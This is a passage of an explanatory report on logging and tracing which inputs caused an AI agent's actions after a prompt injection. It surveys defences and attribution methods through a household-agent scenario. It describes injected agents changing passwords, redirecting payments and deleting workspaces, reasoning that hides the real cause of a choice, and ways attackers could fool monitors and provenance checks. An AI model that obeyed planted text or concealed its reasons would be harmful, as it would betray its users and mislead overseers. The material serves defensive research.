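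The full reasoning also has gaps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity in which some models settled on an answer early and went on writing reasoning for show. The reasoning can also omit causes when nobody has planted a hint. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when that title came first, and in four of 30 when the researchers moved it to the end. The title's position in the list was the most important cause of the choice, but the reasoning omitted it.

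### Whether an injected agent names the injection

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studies agents that encounter injected instructions while carrying out banking tasks, a setting closer to real agent use than exam questions. The researchers cut the reasoning off partway and let the model continue from that point four more times, to see whether it had already decided. They also had other models act as monitors, which read the unfinished reasoning and estimated whether the agent would follow the injected instructions.

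In one case, an injection told the agent to change the account password. In the first half of its reasoning, the agent discussed a search for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It mentioned neither a password nor the injected text, yet it changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations. The first half of an agent's reasoning can therefore omit a decision that is already almost certain. The agent may have mentioned the password later in its reasoning, so this case doesn't show that a complete record would have omitted it too.

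In another case, the agent did discuss the injected instruction openly, but mistook it for a note from the user. It wavered between the user's task and the instruction before redirecting a scheduled payment to the attacker's account, and all four continuations did the same. The two weaker monitors gave the partial reasoning the lowest possible danger score.

In the banking situations where the agent sometimes complied with the injection and sometimes resisted it, the agent discussed the injection in most of the runs where it complied and in nearly half of those where it resisted. Its early reasoning showed whether it had noticed the injected text, but was little help in predicting what it would do.

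The payment case resembles Thursday's run in the household. Even completely faithful reasoning from Thursday would lead the investigator only to the household orders, because the agent found the instruction there. Monday's reasoning is more valuable because the agent read the invitation in that run. A system that saved reasoning only for runs with a visible effect on the house would have discarded Monday's.

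### What weight a recorded reason can bear

If Monday's deliberation names the invitation, the investigator can use other records to check whether the invitation was in the agent's context by then and whether it contains the words the agent attributed to it. An odd phrase that appears in both the deliberation and the invitation, and nowhere else, would be strong evidence that the agent took it from the invitation. The investigator would still need the file's history to confirm that the phrase ended up in the new standing order.

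A deliberation that doesn't mention planted text is much weaker evidence. As a rough calculation, suppose that other evidence puts the chance that planted text influenced an action at 50 per cent. Suppose also that the deliberation mentions such an influence 70 per cent of the time, about the average in Young's test, and never mentions text that had no influence. If the deliberation doesn't mention the text, the chance of influence falls to 23 per cent. With the 25 per cent rate that Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it falls only to 43 per cent. Deliberations also mention injections that the agent resisted, which makes the lack of a mention even less informative. These rates come from exam questions and can't be applied directly to a home agent, but neither a 23 nor a 43 per cent chance would justify ruling out the invitation as an influence.

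Agreement among the agent's own statements adds little evidence. The deliberation, the reason in the tool call and the notification all come from the same model, which had the same planted order in its context, so if all three describe a routine airing, the investigator still has only one account. Support has to come from something the model did not write, such as the software's record of what entered the context. Those records can also be false, as the tampering that METR found shows, and in that case the reasoning helped to expose them. An incomplete deliberation can therefore support or challenge another record, as long as nobody treats its omissions as evidence.

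A recorded reason also cannot show that an action was authorised. If Thursday's deliberation contains the sentence "the owner has authorised this copy", that is evidence of how the agent understood the order, but other records are needed to establish whether the owner did authorise the copy. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer should decide whether to allow an action and record that decision, along with any human approval. The record of permission would then not depend on the model's interpretation.

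The log also has to distinguish causes the model reports from links the software observed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, treats the origin of each recorded link as one of its attributes. In the household's log, the origin of "the agent cited the household orders" would be the model, and the origin of "the software loaded the household orders at 11:00:01" would be the recorder, the software that writes the log.

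## Recording which inputs supplied each action

Monday's run read a whole calendar, so a tool like BackTracker would leave the investigator with every appointment as a possible cause. A third view of what to record is that the software should log, with each tool call, where every value in the call came from. The investigator could then use the log to identify the invitation as the source.

Recording which inputs supplied each action helps distinguish actions that look the same but have different causes. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that can email a woman called Lily. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to write to her. In another, the user asks it only to delete a calendar event, but planted text tells it to send Lily a message written by the attacker. An ordinary log would show an email to Lily in both cases. A record of inputs would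 also show that her address came from the user's request in the first case and from something the agent had read in the second. The attacker cannot change how the planted text reached the agent, however he words it.

There is also a reason to record sources during the run and not to work them out later. While the agent is running, the software has the full context and can save a reference to any item in it. By the time an investigator looks, someone may have deleted the invitation or overwritten the file, and the model may answer differently if anyone runs it again. With sources recorded, the household's log would include these entries:

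```
time       entry                                     source of the value
Mon 08:00  household orders: add weekly airing       calendar entry 7 (invitation)
Thu 11:00  command: copy occupancy history           household orders, as changed Mon 08:00
```

The investigator could get from the copy to the invitation in two steps. Everything depends on how the software filled in the last column.

### Describing a run in PROV

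In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general vocabulary for such records. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a file or a message. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an activity, so the term covers more than AI agents.

In Monday's run, the entities include the invitation, the weather forecast, and the old and new versions of the orders file. The activity is the briefing run. The household's AI agent is a PROV agent, and so is the owner for whom it acts. PROV then connects them with relations:

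| Relation | Monday's run |
|---|---|
| Usage | The run used the invitation, the forecast and the old orders file |
| Generation | The run generated the new orders file |
| Derivation | The new file derives from the old file and the invitation |

The software can observe usage and generation because it fetched the invitation and saved the file. It cannot observe derivation this way, because the forecast was in the same context and no operation on the computer shows that the airing order came from the invitation rather than the forecast. PROV provides a way to record a derivation but no method for identifying one.

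### How Agent-Sentry fills in the sources

Agent-Sentry checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those that look like the result of an injection. To do this, it builds a provenance graph, whose edges show which earlier inputs and actions fed into each later action. A log could store the same graph.

The graph has a node for the user's prompt and a node for each tool call. Every argument of a call (a named setting, such as a recipient or an amount) has a source set, which lists the earlier nodes that supplied its value. An edge labelled with the argument's name runs from each source to the call. For a payment, the edge labelled "recipient" might come from the prompt and the edge labelled "amount" from a call that read a file. Each argument also has a derivation type, which is "verbatim" if the value was copied, "derived" if it was worked out from its source, and "generated" if the model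 made it up.

The model generates all of this information itself. Agent-Sentry adds instructions to the system prompt and required fields to each tool's format, and the model fills in these fields with the sources of every value. The software removes the fields before it runs the tool. Because the model generates the source set, an attacker could dictate it, just like the reason in a tool call. For example, the attacker could tell the agent to name the user's prompt as the source.

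Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge the problem and reduce it with text searches. If the model claims to have copied a value from a trusted source, the software checks that the value appears there. Whatever source the model named, the software also searches for the value in the results of all earlier untrusted retrievals, which are calls that read material outsiders can write, such as emails. This second search skips values shorter than three characters.

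If the model names a source that matches no node in the graph, Agent-Sentry labels it "unknown" and treats it as hostile. Without this rule, an agent could avoid being flagged by citing a call that never happened. The rule suits a defence, which has to decide at once. A log should instead keep the label "unknown" and the unmatched reference, since the model may have made a mistake.

These searches work well for an account number copied from an email, but less well when the model has translated, summarised or calculated the value, because the new text may not appear in any source. They can also match unrelated messages, since a phrase like "living room" might appear in a dozen messages that had nothing to do with the action. The published evaluation includes no figure for how often the source sets are correct.

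### Counting untrusted hops

A planted value can pass through several retrievals before it reaches an action. Sequeira and Iqbal measure this with the untrusted hop depth, which they define as follows:

- A source counts 0 if it is the user's prompt or a call to anything other than an untrusted retrieval tool.
- A call to an untrusted retrieval tool counts 1, plus the largest depth among its own arguments.
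- An argument's depth is the largest count among its sources, or 0 if it has none.

Suppose the user gives the agent the address of a web page. The page names a shared note, and the agent reads the note and runs a shell command in it. Outsiders can write to both the page and the note.

| Call | Source of its argument | Depth of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page | User's prompt | 0 |
| Read the note | The page | 1 + 0 = 1 |
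| Run the command | The note | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of two or more as the sign of a laundered injection. But the count depends on the route the text takes and on which tools the developer trusts. If the agent had copied the command from the page into a note and then read the note back, the depth would be at most 1, because writing a note is an action, not an untrusted retrieval, and the count stops there. If the developer had classed the note tool as trusted, the depth would be 0, even though the attacker's text had travelled just as far.

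In the household case, the planted order also passed through a file. Agent-Sentry's graph covers a single run, so Thursday's run would have no edge to the invitation unless the recorder linked the two versions of the file to the runs that wrote and read them.

### What the evaluation measured

Agent-Sentry first uses the graph to classify each action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous, with either a trained classifier or a set of rules. For ambiguous actions, it then compares sensitive values, such as recipients, with a list from earlier harmless runs. A language model judges the remaining cases.

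Sequeira and Iqbal tested this by replaying recorded runs from seven agents that did jobs such as banking, travel booking and shopping. Their own dataset has 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 in which an injection succeeded. They also produced 670 runs from the tasks in two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| Runs tested | Runs used to fit the system | Method | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
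|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dataset | Other tasks in the same dataset | Classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Own dataset | Other tasks in the same dataset | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Existing benchmarks | Own dataset | Classifier | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Existing benchmarks | Own dataset | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Existing benchmarks | Other runs from the same benchmarks | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Existing benchmarks | The same runs | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

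The figures in the last row are from the paper's abstract. Sequeira and Iqbal defend that test as a fair comparison with systems whose rules cover the whole benchmark in advance, but it is weak evidence of how Agent-Sentry handles new situations, for which the rows above are a better guide. Agent-Sentry allowed fewer harmless runs on the existing benchmarks partly because prompts there, such as "pay the bill", leave the details to a file. A legitimate account number then comes from the same kind of source as a planted one.

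Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8 and 92.3 per cent of attacks when the researchers worded the injections in three different ways, which supports the claim that sources are harder to disguise than words. However, the judge model did about as well without the rest of the system when its prompt was carefully tuned, allowing 98.0 per cent of harmless runs in the researchers' dataset and blocking 95.4 per cent of attacks. With an untuned prompt, those figures fell to 82.0 and 75.5 per cent. High blocking rates are therefore weak evidence that the system records the right sources, which an investigator needs more than correct blocking decisions.

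### Labels that stay with the data

In other systems, the software attaches labels to data and passes them on as the agent works. FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) uses integrity labels, which show how far to trust a piece of data, and confidentiality labels, which restrict where it may go. On Thursday, such labels could have added to the copy command's entry that the occupancy history was private and that the shared folder was open to people who should not see it. An integrity label on the order would help only if the file had kept the invitation's low rating. Even then, an "untrusted" label narrows the search only to a class of sources, so the log would still need a reference to the invitation itself.

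CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues in the same year, separates the choice of actions from the data those actions handle. One model plans the run from the user's request alone, and the software restricts later tool calls to that plan. If a log stored the plan with the calls, an investigator could see which part of the request led to each call and separately trace where the call's values came from.

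*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, a broader graph for investigators. It has nodes for lasting components, such as tools and long-term memory, and for stages of a run, such as the goal, the context, a decision and an action. Nodes can also record details such as the source of a tool's settings or whether a user confirmed the action. Unlike Agent-Sentry's graph, Agent-BOM can connect separate sessions through what the agent wrote to memory and later read.

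Li and colleagues built Agent-BOM as a plugin for OpenClaw and tried it on four staged attacks. In one, an attacker presented a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule in memory and ran the command in a later session. The graph joined the original message, the saved rule and the deletion in one path. This shows that the format can represent a whole attack, but Li and colleagues do not report how often its links were correct. Agent-BOM can also only record what the surrounding software exposes, so its graph will have gaps if that software does not record how it assembled the model's context.

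### Which links a recorder can observe

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort the links in a provenance record into nine types. Their classification shows how much of this a recorder can observe:

| Link | Meaning | How a system can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate | A step read or produced an item | The software logs it |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one | The software logs it if the store keeps versions |
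| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen | The software logs it if it started the step in response to an event |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Someone compares the contents |
| Depend on | Something shaped a step's arguments or behaviour | Only by inference |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | One item bears on whether another is true or still valid | A person or model judges it, or the agent asserts it |

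A call log already contains most of the first row. The third view also needs "derive" and "depend on", and the survey argues that a log of uses cannot establish dependence, however detailed it is. An agent may read a file and ignore it. Establishing dependence requires rerunning the step with the item changed or removed, or tracking the flow of information through the system.

The survey cites Agent-Sentry as a system that records use and generation, and says that such links always come from the software. This is true of Agent-Sentry's sequence of tool calls, but its source sets come from the model's own reports, which are the weakest kind of link by the survey's standard.

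Wang and colleagues find that systems usually record one part of the chain well. CaMeL, FIDES and Agent-Sentry follow individual arguments, while other systems check whether a document supports a claim. All seven agent memory systems they compare keep at least some record of what the agent stored and retrieved, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or checks a memory against the evidence for it. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests a complete chain. The team chose and rated the works without an independent second rater, so these findings apply only to the works it selected.

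### When every action is tainted

Security researchers call data tainted if it comes from an untrusted source, and a tracking system passes the taint on to anything a program computes from it. This can be precise in an ordinary program. If a program adds two numbers and prints an unrelated third, any taint on the first two doesn't spread to the output. But a language model computes each output from its entire context, so a cautious tracking system has to treat every later action as affected by everything in the context.

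Suppose Monday's context held 14 items: 12 appointments, a weather forecast and the orders file. If the agent then made three tool calls with two arguments each, the tracker would record 84 links, and only a few would help to explain anything. The taint would also spread to later runs. If the agent changed the orders file after reading the calendar, even just to correct a spelling mistake, the whole file would be tainted, and so would everything the agent did on Thursday.

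Agent-Sentry avoids this by assigning sources to individual values, but it relies on the model's report and on text searches that can miss a reworded value. CaMeL avoids it by keeping outside text away from the model that plans the run, which keeps the plan free of taint from the start but makes the agent less flexible. When Sequeira and Iqbal ran CaMeL on the existing benchmarks, it blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks but completed only 31.0 per cent of harmless tasks, and none for three of the seven agents. An agent that acts without being asked would be even harder to run this way. A scheduled message such as "carry out any household orders that are due" contains too little for a plan, so the planner would have to read the orders file to make one.

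Supporters of the third view have a better reply when the purpose is to keep a log, because extra links in a log don't block useful work the way a defence that taints everything does. The recorder can store the broad link ("in the context when the agent made this call") separately from the narrow one ("named by the model as the source"). Investigators would start with the narrow links. If those were false, the real source should still be among the 14 items, as long as the recorder had captured the full context.

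### Actions with no value to trace

Suppose a planted email causes an agent to clear its memory with a tool that takes no arguments. The call has no values to trace, so it has no source set. Agent-Sentry's design depends on injected actions having at least one argument from an untrusted retrieval, but this action has none. Its hop depth is 0, the same as for an action based entirely on the user's prompt.

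The second stage of checking makes the gap worse. Under the rule as Sequeira and Iqbal print it, this stage refers a call to the judge model only if a value fails its checks, or if the call has arguments but none of a kind it can check. It allows all other calls, so if the first stage classified the memory-clearing call as ambiguous, the second would let it through without referring it to the judge. The first stage might still block the call, because it also checks the order of actions, and this one may never have followed an email in harmless runs.

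Arguments with only a few possible values cause a similar problem. The setting "open" for a shutter could have come from almost anywhere, so finding it with a text search would prove little. Planted text can also stop an agent from sending an alert, which leaves no tool call to annotate.

One remedy is to give the choice of tool its own source set, so that the model has to name what led it to clear the memory. Agent-BOM can record this even when the call has no arguments, because it links each decision to the tool it selected and links stages of a run that influenced one another. But if the software takes those links from the model's reasoning, they are only as reliable as that reasoning. CaMeL is more reliable where it can be used, because it would run a call to clear the memory only if the call appeared in a plan made from the user's request. Another option is to look for the missing link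 after the incident.

Without any of these, the recorder can still list what the agent read between the trigger and the call. If the agent started, read one email and cleared its memory, that list is short enough to be useful. After a morning briefing with 12 appointments, the list leaves the investigator with much the same set of possible sources to check as BackTracker would.

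## Reconstructing the cause after the incident

In the fourth view, the software keeps all of the model's inputs and outputs, and investigators work out the cause once they know which action looks suspicious. This approach doesn't rely on tracing values during the run, which fails when a call has no arguments.

The best argument for reconstructing the cause afterwards is that nobody knows during a run which actions will matter. A recorder that assigns causes during the run has to do so for every harmless call, quickly and with little computation, using whatever method its developer chose in advance. An investigator has one action to explain, can use hours of computing time on it, and may know more by then, such as who can open the shared folder. If one method identifies the weather forecast as the cause, the investigator can try another on the same records. But if the model recorded a wrong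 source label during the run and the context wasn't kept, nobody can correct it.

Complete records also help trace ordinary faults. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) had a model read stored runs backwards from a user's complaint to find the faulty prompt, document or tool description. In a test on 60 artificial conversations, the model identified the step at fault 72.7 per cent of the time, largely by following remarks in the agent's reasoning such as "According to the KB" (the knowledge base).

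The relevant lines are harder to find in long records. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1 at identifying the cause of each failure. Asking it three more times to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479, but telling it each time to look for evidence it hadn't yet read raised it to 0.608. With GPT-5.5, the two kinds of prompt worked equally well. The study did not involve planted text, but a model investigating an injection from a long log may also settle on the first plausible cause.

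### Working backwards from one action

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by starting from the suspicious action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a web page and upload it to a code repository. Text planted on the page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, fetch the user's emails, verify the repository account and clear its working memory. Between these actions, the agent continues the user's task. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory still needs to find the key urgently, because the attacker can use it until somebody revokes it.

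AgentTracer first searches the log for the suspicious action and cuts the log back to the nearest earlier user request. If several entries match, it starts with the newest and moves to an older one only if it can't reconstruct a complete attack. It also drops failed tool calls.

AgentTracer then builds a graph of what is left. The user's request is one node, and each object that a successful tool call fetched, created or changed is another. To draw the links, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and extracts what each decision was based on, what the agent intended to do and what result it expected. AgentTracer matches each decision with a tool call that took place. This lets it connect even a call with no arguments. For example, if the agent wrote that an instruction on the web page was to clear its memory, the graph links the memory-clearing call to that page.

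The next step is to compare each call with what the user authorised. Requests omit many details, so AgentTracer fills them in using rules about 11 types of operation. For example, one rule allows the agent to find and read a file before sending it. Yao and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a request to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to a named auditor. The violations in this table are invented.

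| Check | What it covers | Possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether the user asked for this operation or it supports one the user asked for | Deleting the payroll file |
| Target | Whether the file, person or account is within the task | Sending the summary to someone else |
| Constraint | Amounts, conditions and required confirmations | Sending the summary when the total is $800,000 |

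A call passes if it fits at least one part of the task and violates none of the checks that apply. AgentTracer then starts at the suspicious action and traces the failed calls back to the first one. If that call was based on outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection, listing the content as the source and the log line where it entered the context as the injection point. If the first failed call was based on anything else, AgentTracer reports no injection, because the agent may have made a mistake.

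### How often it found the source

Yao and colleagues collected logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks, 356 from AgentDyn and 936 from InjecAgent, and marked the injection point and the malicious calls by hand. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs from Codex, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. They then gave AgentTracer the suspicious action from each of 600 attacks.

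| Attacks | Recognised as injections | Exact injection point found | Attack calls recovered | Recovered calls that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from AgentDyn | 98.67% | 93.33% | 89.24% | 91.11% |
| 300 from InjecAgent | 96.00% | 95.00% | 91.25% | 96.00% |
| Average | 97.34% | 94.17% | 90.25% | 93.56% |

The background noise is a weaker test than its size suggests, because AgentTracer discards nearly all of it when it cuts the log. In a separate sample of 100 attacks, the normal version found 91 per cent of injection points, and the system still found 89 per cent when a model read the whole history instead of the cut log. Linking calls only in order of time lowered the share found to 74 per cent, and asking a model to judge each call without the structured rules lowered it to 64 per cent.

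The researchers compared AgentTracer with five published methods and two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, on another 100 attacks. They asked the two agents to trace each attack directly.

| Method | Exact injection point found | Attack calls recovered | Recovered calls that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70% | 46.22% | 50.98% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 44.80% | 50.20% |
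| Agent-BOM | 43% | 50.92% | 45.89% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 47.97% | 91.40% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88.28% | 75.41% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94.10% | 53.62% |
| ARGUS | 70% | 80.28% | 66.79% |
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88.07% | 93.18% |

The researchers had to rebuild some of the published methods from their descriptions, which may have lowered those methods' scores. Still, the first two rows are useful to an owner who has only a log and an ordinary agent. That agent would probably find where the injected text came in but miss more than half of what the attacker did afterwards.

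AgentTracer made most of its errors when reading the agent's reasoning. The model sometimes extracted the wrong source or operation, or failed to match two names for the same thing. Agents also strayed from their tasks without an injection, which added false leads. In 100 logs with no attack, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5 per cent) as outside the user's request. The researchers didn't run the final trace on those logs, so they didn't measure how often it would attribute a suspicious action with a harmless cause to an injection.

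The method also works only if the agent recorded its reasoning. Matching a decision to a tool call confirms that the call took place, but not that the source named in the reasoning led to it.

### When nobody made a request

AgentTracer assumes that the log is intact, which may not be true for a household agent. Yao and colleagues consider attackers who can plant text but can't alter the log or the user's request. In their example, the agent clears its own memory, so the trace works only if the agent can't also clear the log.

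The other assumption is that the attack lies between the nearest user request and the suspicious action. A timer started Thursday's run, and the last user request before it might have been to dim the lights on Wednesday evening. Compared with that request, everything the agent did on Thursday would look unauthorised, even actions the owner's genuine orders required.

The investigator could instead treat the job's message, "carry out any household orders that are due", as the request. But AgentTracer allows a request to leave the details to a file. If a user says "configure the system according to standard.txt", the file may supply the steps. By the same rule, the orders file could supply Thursday's steps, so copying the occupancy history would pass the comparison.

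Even if the copy failed, the trace would stop at the orders file. AgentTracer builds its nodes from the request and tool results, and OpenClaw inserts such files into the context without a tool call, so the file might be missing from the graph. If it did appear, AgentTracer would probably treat it as the owner's file rather than outside content, and report no injection.

Yao and colleagues suggest extending AgentTracer to trace text planted in an earlier session. It would look for the call that created or changed the file containing the text, build a second graph for that run and join the two graphs. They tried this on 45 cases and found more than 85 per cent of the injection points, but left the result out of their formal evaluation because the sample was too small and narrow.

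In the household, the extension would lead to Monday's run, where the comparison should work better. The agent's task in that run was to prepare a briefing, which gave it no reason to write a new standing order, and that change traces back to an invitation from outside. The investigator would still need Monday's version of the briefing job's message to use in place of a user request.

### Taking one item out of the context

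AgentTracer interprets a finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a log alone can't distinguish what caused an action from what merely occurred alongside it. They want investigators to change the history and run the agent again. They would also accept a method that only reads logs if researchers had measured its accuracy on cases confirmed by such experiments. AgentTracer was tested on cases with hand-marked answers.

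The simplest experiment is to take one item out of the context and see whether the action becomes less likely. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use this leave-one-out method to detect injections before an agent does something risky, such as sending a message or running a command. They define the score of an item X for a proposed action Y, in the context C, as:

```
score of X  =  log P(Y | C)  −  log P(Y | C without X)
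```

P(Y | C) is the probability that the model produces the action given the whole context. A score of zero means removing the item makes no difference, and a high score means the action depends heavily on the item. CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the model's output, because longer outputs tend to produce larger differences.

Here is an invented example for Monday's change to the household orders, using natural logarithms and an output of 20 tokens.

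| Item removed | Probability of the same change | Score | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | | |
| Briefing job's message | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| Invitation | 0.003 | 5.30 | 0.265 |
| Weather forecast | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

CausalArmor flags an untrusted item if its score per token is higher than the score for the user's request minus a chosen margin. Here, the job's message takes the place of the request. With a margin of zero, CausalArmor flags the invitation, since 0.265 is more than 0.009, but not the forecast. A margin of 0.01 would flag the forecast too. Dividing by the action's length doesn't change the order of the scores for a single action, but it lets the developer use the same margin for short and long actions.

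CausalArmor worked well as a defence in a test with a shop assistant, where another model adapted the planted instructions to the conversation. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 3.7 per cent of the time with CausalArmor. The assistant completed 71.0 per cent of harmless tasks with CausalArmor, down from 73.6 per cent. As with Agent-Sentry, though, a high blocking rate doesn't show that the system identified the right source.

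Many model providers don't supply the probabilities, so CausalArmor calculates the scores with a smaller open model, usually one with 12 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found that stand-ins of this size stopped nearly all the attacks, but they didn't check whether the scores matched those of the agent's own model item by item. An investigator who uses a stand-in therefore measures what would have influenced the stand-in, which may differ from what influenced the agent.

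An item can also be hard to remove completely. If the agent has already written "I should add the weekly airing", the model may repeat the instruction from its own reasoning even after the invitation is removed. When Kim and colleagues cleaned the planted text but left the later reasoning in place, average attack success rose from 0.29 to 1.75 per cent. CausalArmor therefore replaces that reasoning with a placeholder before the agent tries again, but the log should keep the original.

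Leave-one-out scores can miss a cause that appears twice. If two invitations contained the same instruction, removing either would leave the other to produce the same action, so both could score close to zero. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may spread their influence across several items to weaken the scores. Removing items in groups would help, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of items.

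### Running the agent again

An investigator who can't get probabilities can run the agent repeatedly and count how often it takes the same action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs a version of this test before every tool call. It keeps the agent's past actions unchanged but has another model rewrite everything the tools returned so that it sounds less like an instruction. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ...". AttriGuard then runs the agent's next step again with the rewritten text.

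If the second run doesn't call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If it calls the same tool with identical arguments, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard keeps the past actions fixed because two runs of the same agent can diverge by chance, and a different call might then have nothing to do with the rewriting.

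AttriGuard blocked every attack in the main tests, which used four models and four types of fixed injection. He and colleagues then let an automated attacker that had information about how the defence worked make up to 200 attempts in each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 24.6 to 82.0 per cent against the other defences in that test. AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini.

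An investigator could run the same test later on a stored context. AttriGuard rewrites all the outside content at once, so a blocked call shows only that something in that content drove the action. Rewriting one item at a time would show which item did. Thursday's run raises another difficulty. He et al. exclude tasks such as "Complete the to-do list in this file" because the user has let the file decide what the agent does, and the household-orders job is the same kind of task. If the investigator softened the language of the orders, the agent might skip a genuine airing as well as the planted one.

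*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program for finding the decision that committed an agent to a bad outcome. The program returns to one step, keeps everything before it, lets the model decide again, and runs the agent to the end. It repeats this many times and counts the bad outcomes. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent issues a refund because of instructions hidden in a message. The call that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

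Restarting from an early step also lets the model make every later decision again, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Suppose the agent looks up the order, decides on a refund and issues it, and that restarting from either of the first two steps leads to a refund half the time, while restarting from the third always does. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which restarting still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision to refund.

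This test could miss a powerful injection. If the planted text stays in the context and the model follows it every time, rerunning the model's decision at any step after the agent read the text won't change the outcome. To test the text itself, an investigator has to use another of the program's operations, such as replacing a tool result or editing the history.

Sometimes two steps cause harm only together, like the two planted invitations that leaked meeting names from Gemini. Shah uses an artificial case where the outcome is bad only if two decisions both go wrong. The published figures imply that each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when the model decides again. If the model makes one decision again while the other stays fixed, the chance of a bad outcome falls from 100 to 30 per cent, so each decision appears to account for 70 percentage points, and the two for 140. If it makes both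 again, the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, so together they account for only 91 points.

The program corrects this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages the effect of each step over every order in which the steps could be set to their bad values. Setting one decision first raises the chance from 9 to 30 per cent, and setting it second raises the chance from 30 to 100, so its share is the average of 21 and 70, or 45.5 points. The program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two decisions and almost nothing for an irrelevant third step. Shah has checked the method only on artificial cases like this, where the cause was known in advance, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

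### What a replay needs

All of these experiments require the software to have saved enough of the original run.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact context, including instructions, tool descriptions and inserted files, in their original order | The agent reads a later version of the household orders |
| Model and version | A newer model ignores planted text that the old one followed |
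| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how much chance affects the choice of words) and any random seed | The replay varies more or less than the original |
| Every tool result | The calendar has changed, or a live tool opens the shutters again |

Saved tool results cover only the calls the agent made in the original run. If the agent is rerun without the invitation and decides to check the traffic, there is no saved result to give it. The investigator can stop there, which is enough to show that the next action changed, or continue with a simulated tool, which makes the rest of the run less certain.

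Even complete records may not be enough to reproduce a hosted model's output. He et al. set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds but still saw occasional differences, mainly, they think, because providers send requests to different versions or machines. Shah found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, replayed exactly. A household that runs its own model therefore has an advantage. With a hosted model, the investigator has to compare the results of many runs.

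Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how a replay can look reliable but be wrong. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched. The final scores never differed, so a check of outcomes alone would have missed the problem. The experiment didn't involve a language model, and the problem's effect on a model's decisions is unknown.

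The investigator should therefore start by replaying the run with nothing removed. If the agent added the airing order in 12 of 20 unedited replays of Monday's run and in none of 20 replays without the invitation, that would be good evidence that the invitation caused the change. If the unedited replays never produced the order, the saved record would probably be missing something, and removing the invitation would prove nothing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish how often a restored run agrees with the original. They found no such figure for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

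The result also depends on where the investigator starts the rerun. If Thursday's context contains only the order, removing the invitation from it would have no effect. Removing the order would test what the agent did with the file, but would not show how the order got into it. To measure the full effect of the invitation, the investigator has to restart from Monday, remove the invitation before the agent reads it, and let the altered run produce its own version of the file for Thursday.

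### Finding where the program let the text in

Tracing an action to a planted document doesn't show which line of code loaded it. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, built a tool called Origin to find that line, so that developers can add a check or a log entry there. Origin looks for function calls in the program's source code, which far outnumber the tool calls a model makes.

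In one case, a research assistant called GPT-Researcher produced a report with false information because someone had poisoned a document in its knowledge base. The log contained the user's question, the research plan, links to web pages and requests to the model provider. These were enough to rule out the web pages and a simple error by the model, but they didn't show which document the program had loaded. The source code contained 1,895 function calls that could have brought in outside content, and 1,518 remained after the log was used to exclude parts of the program that hadn't run. Checking each by hand would have taken hours.

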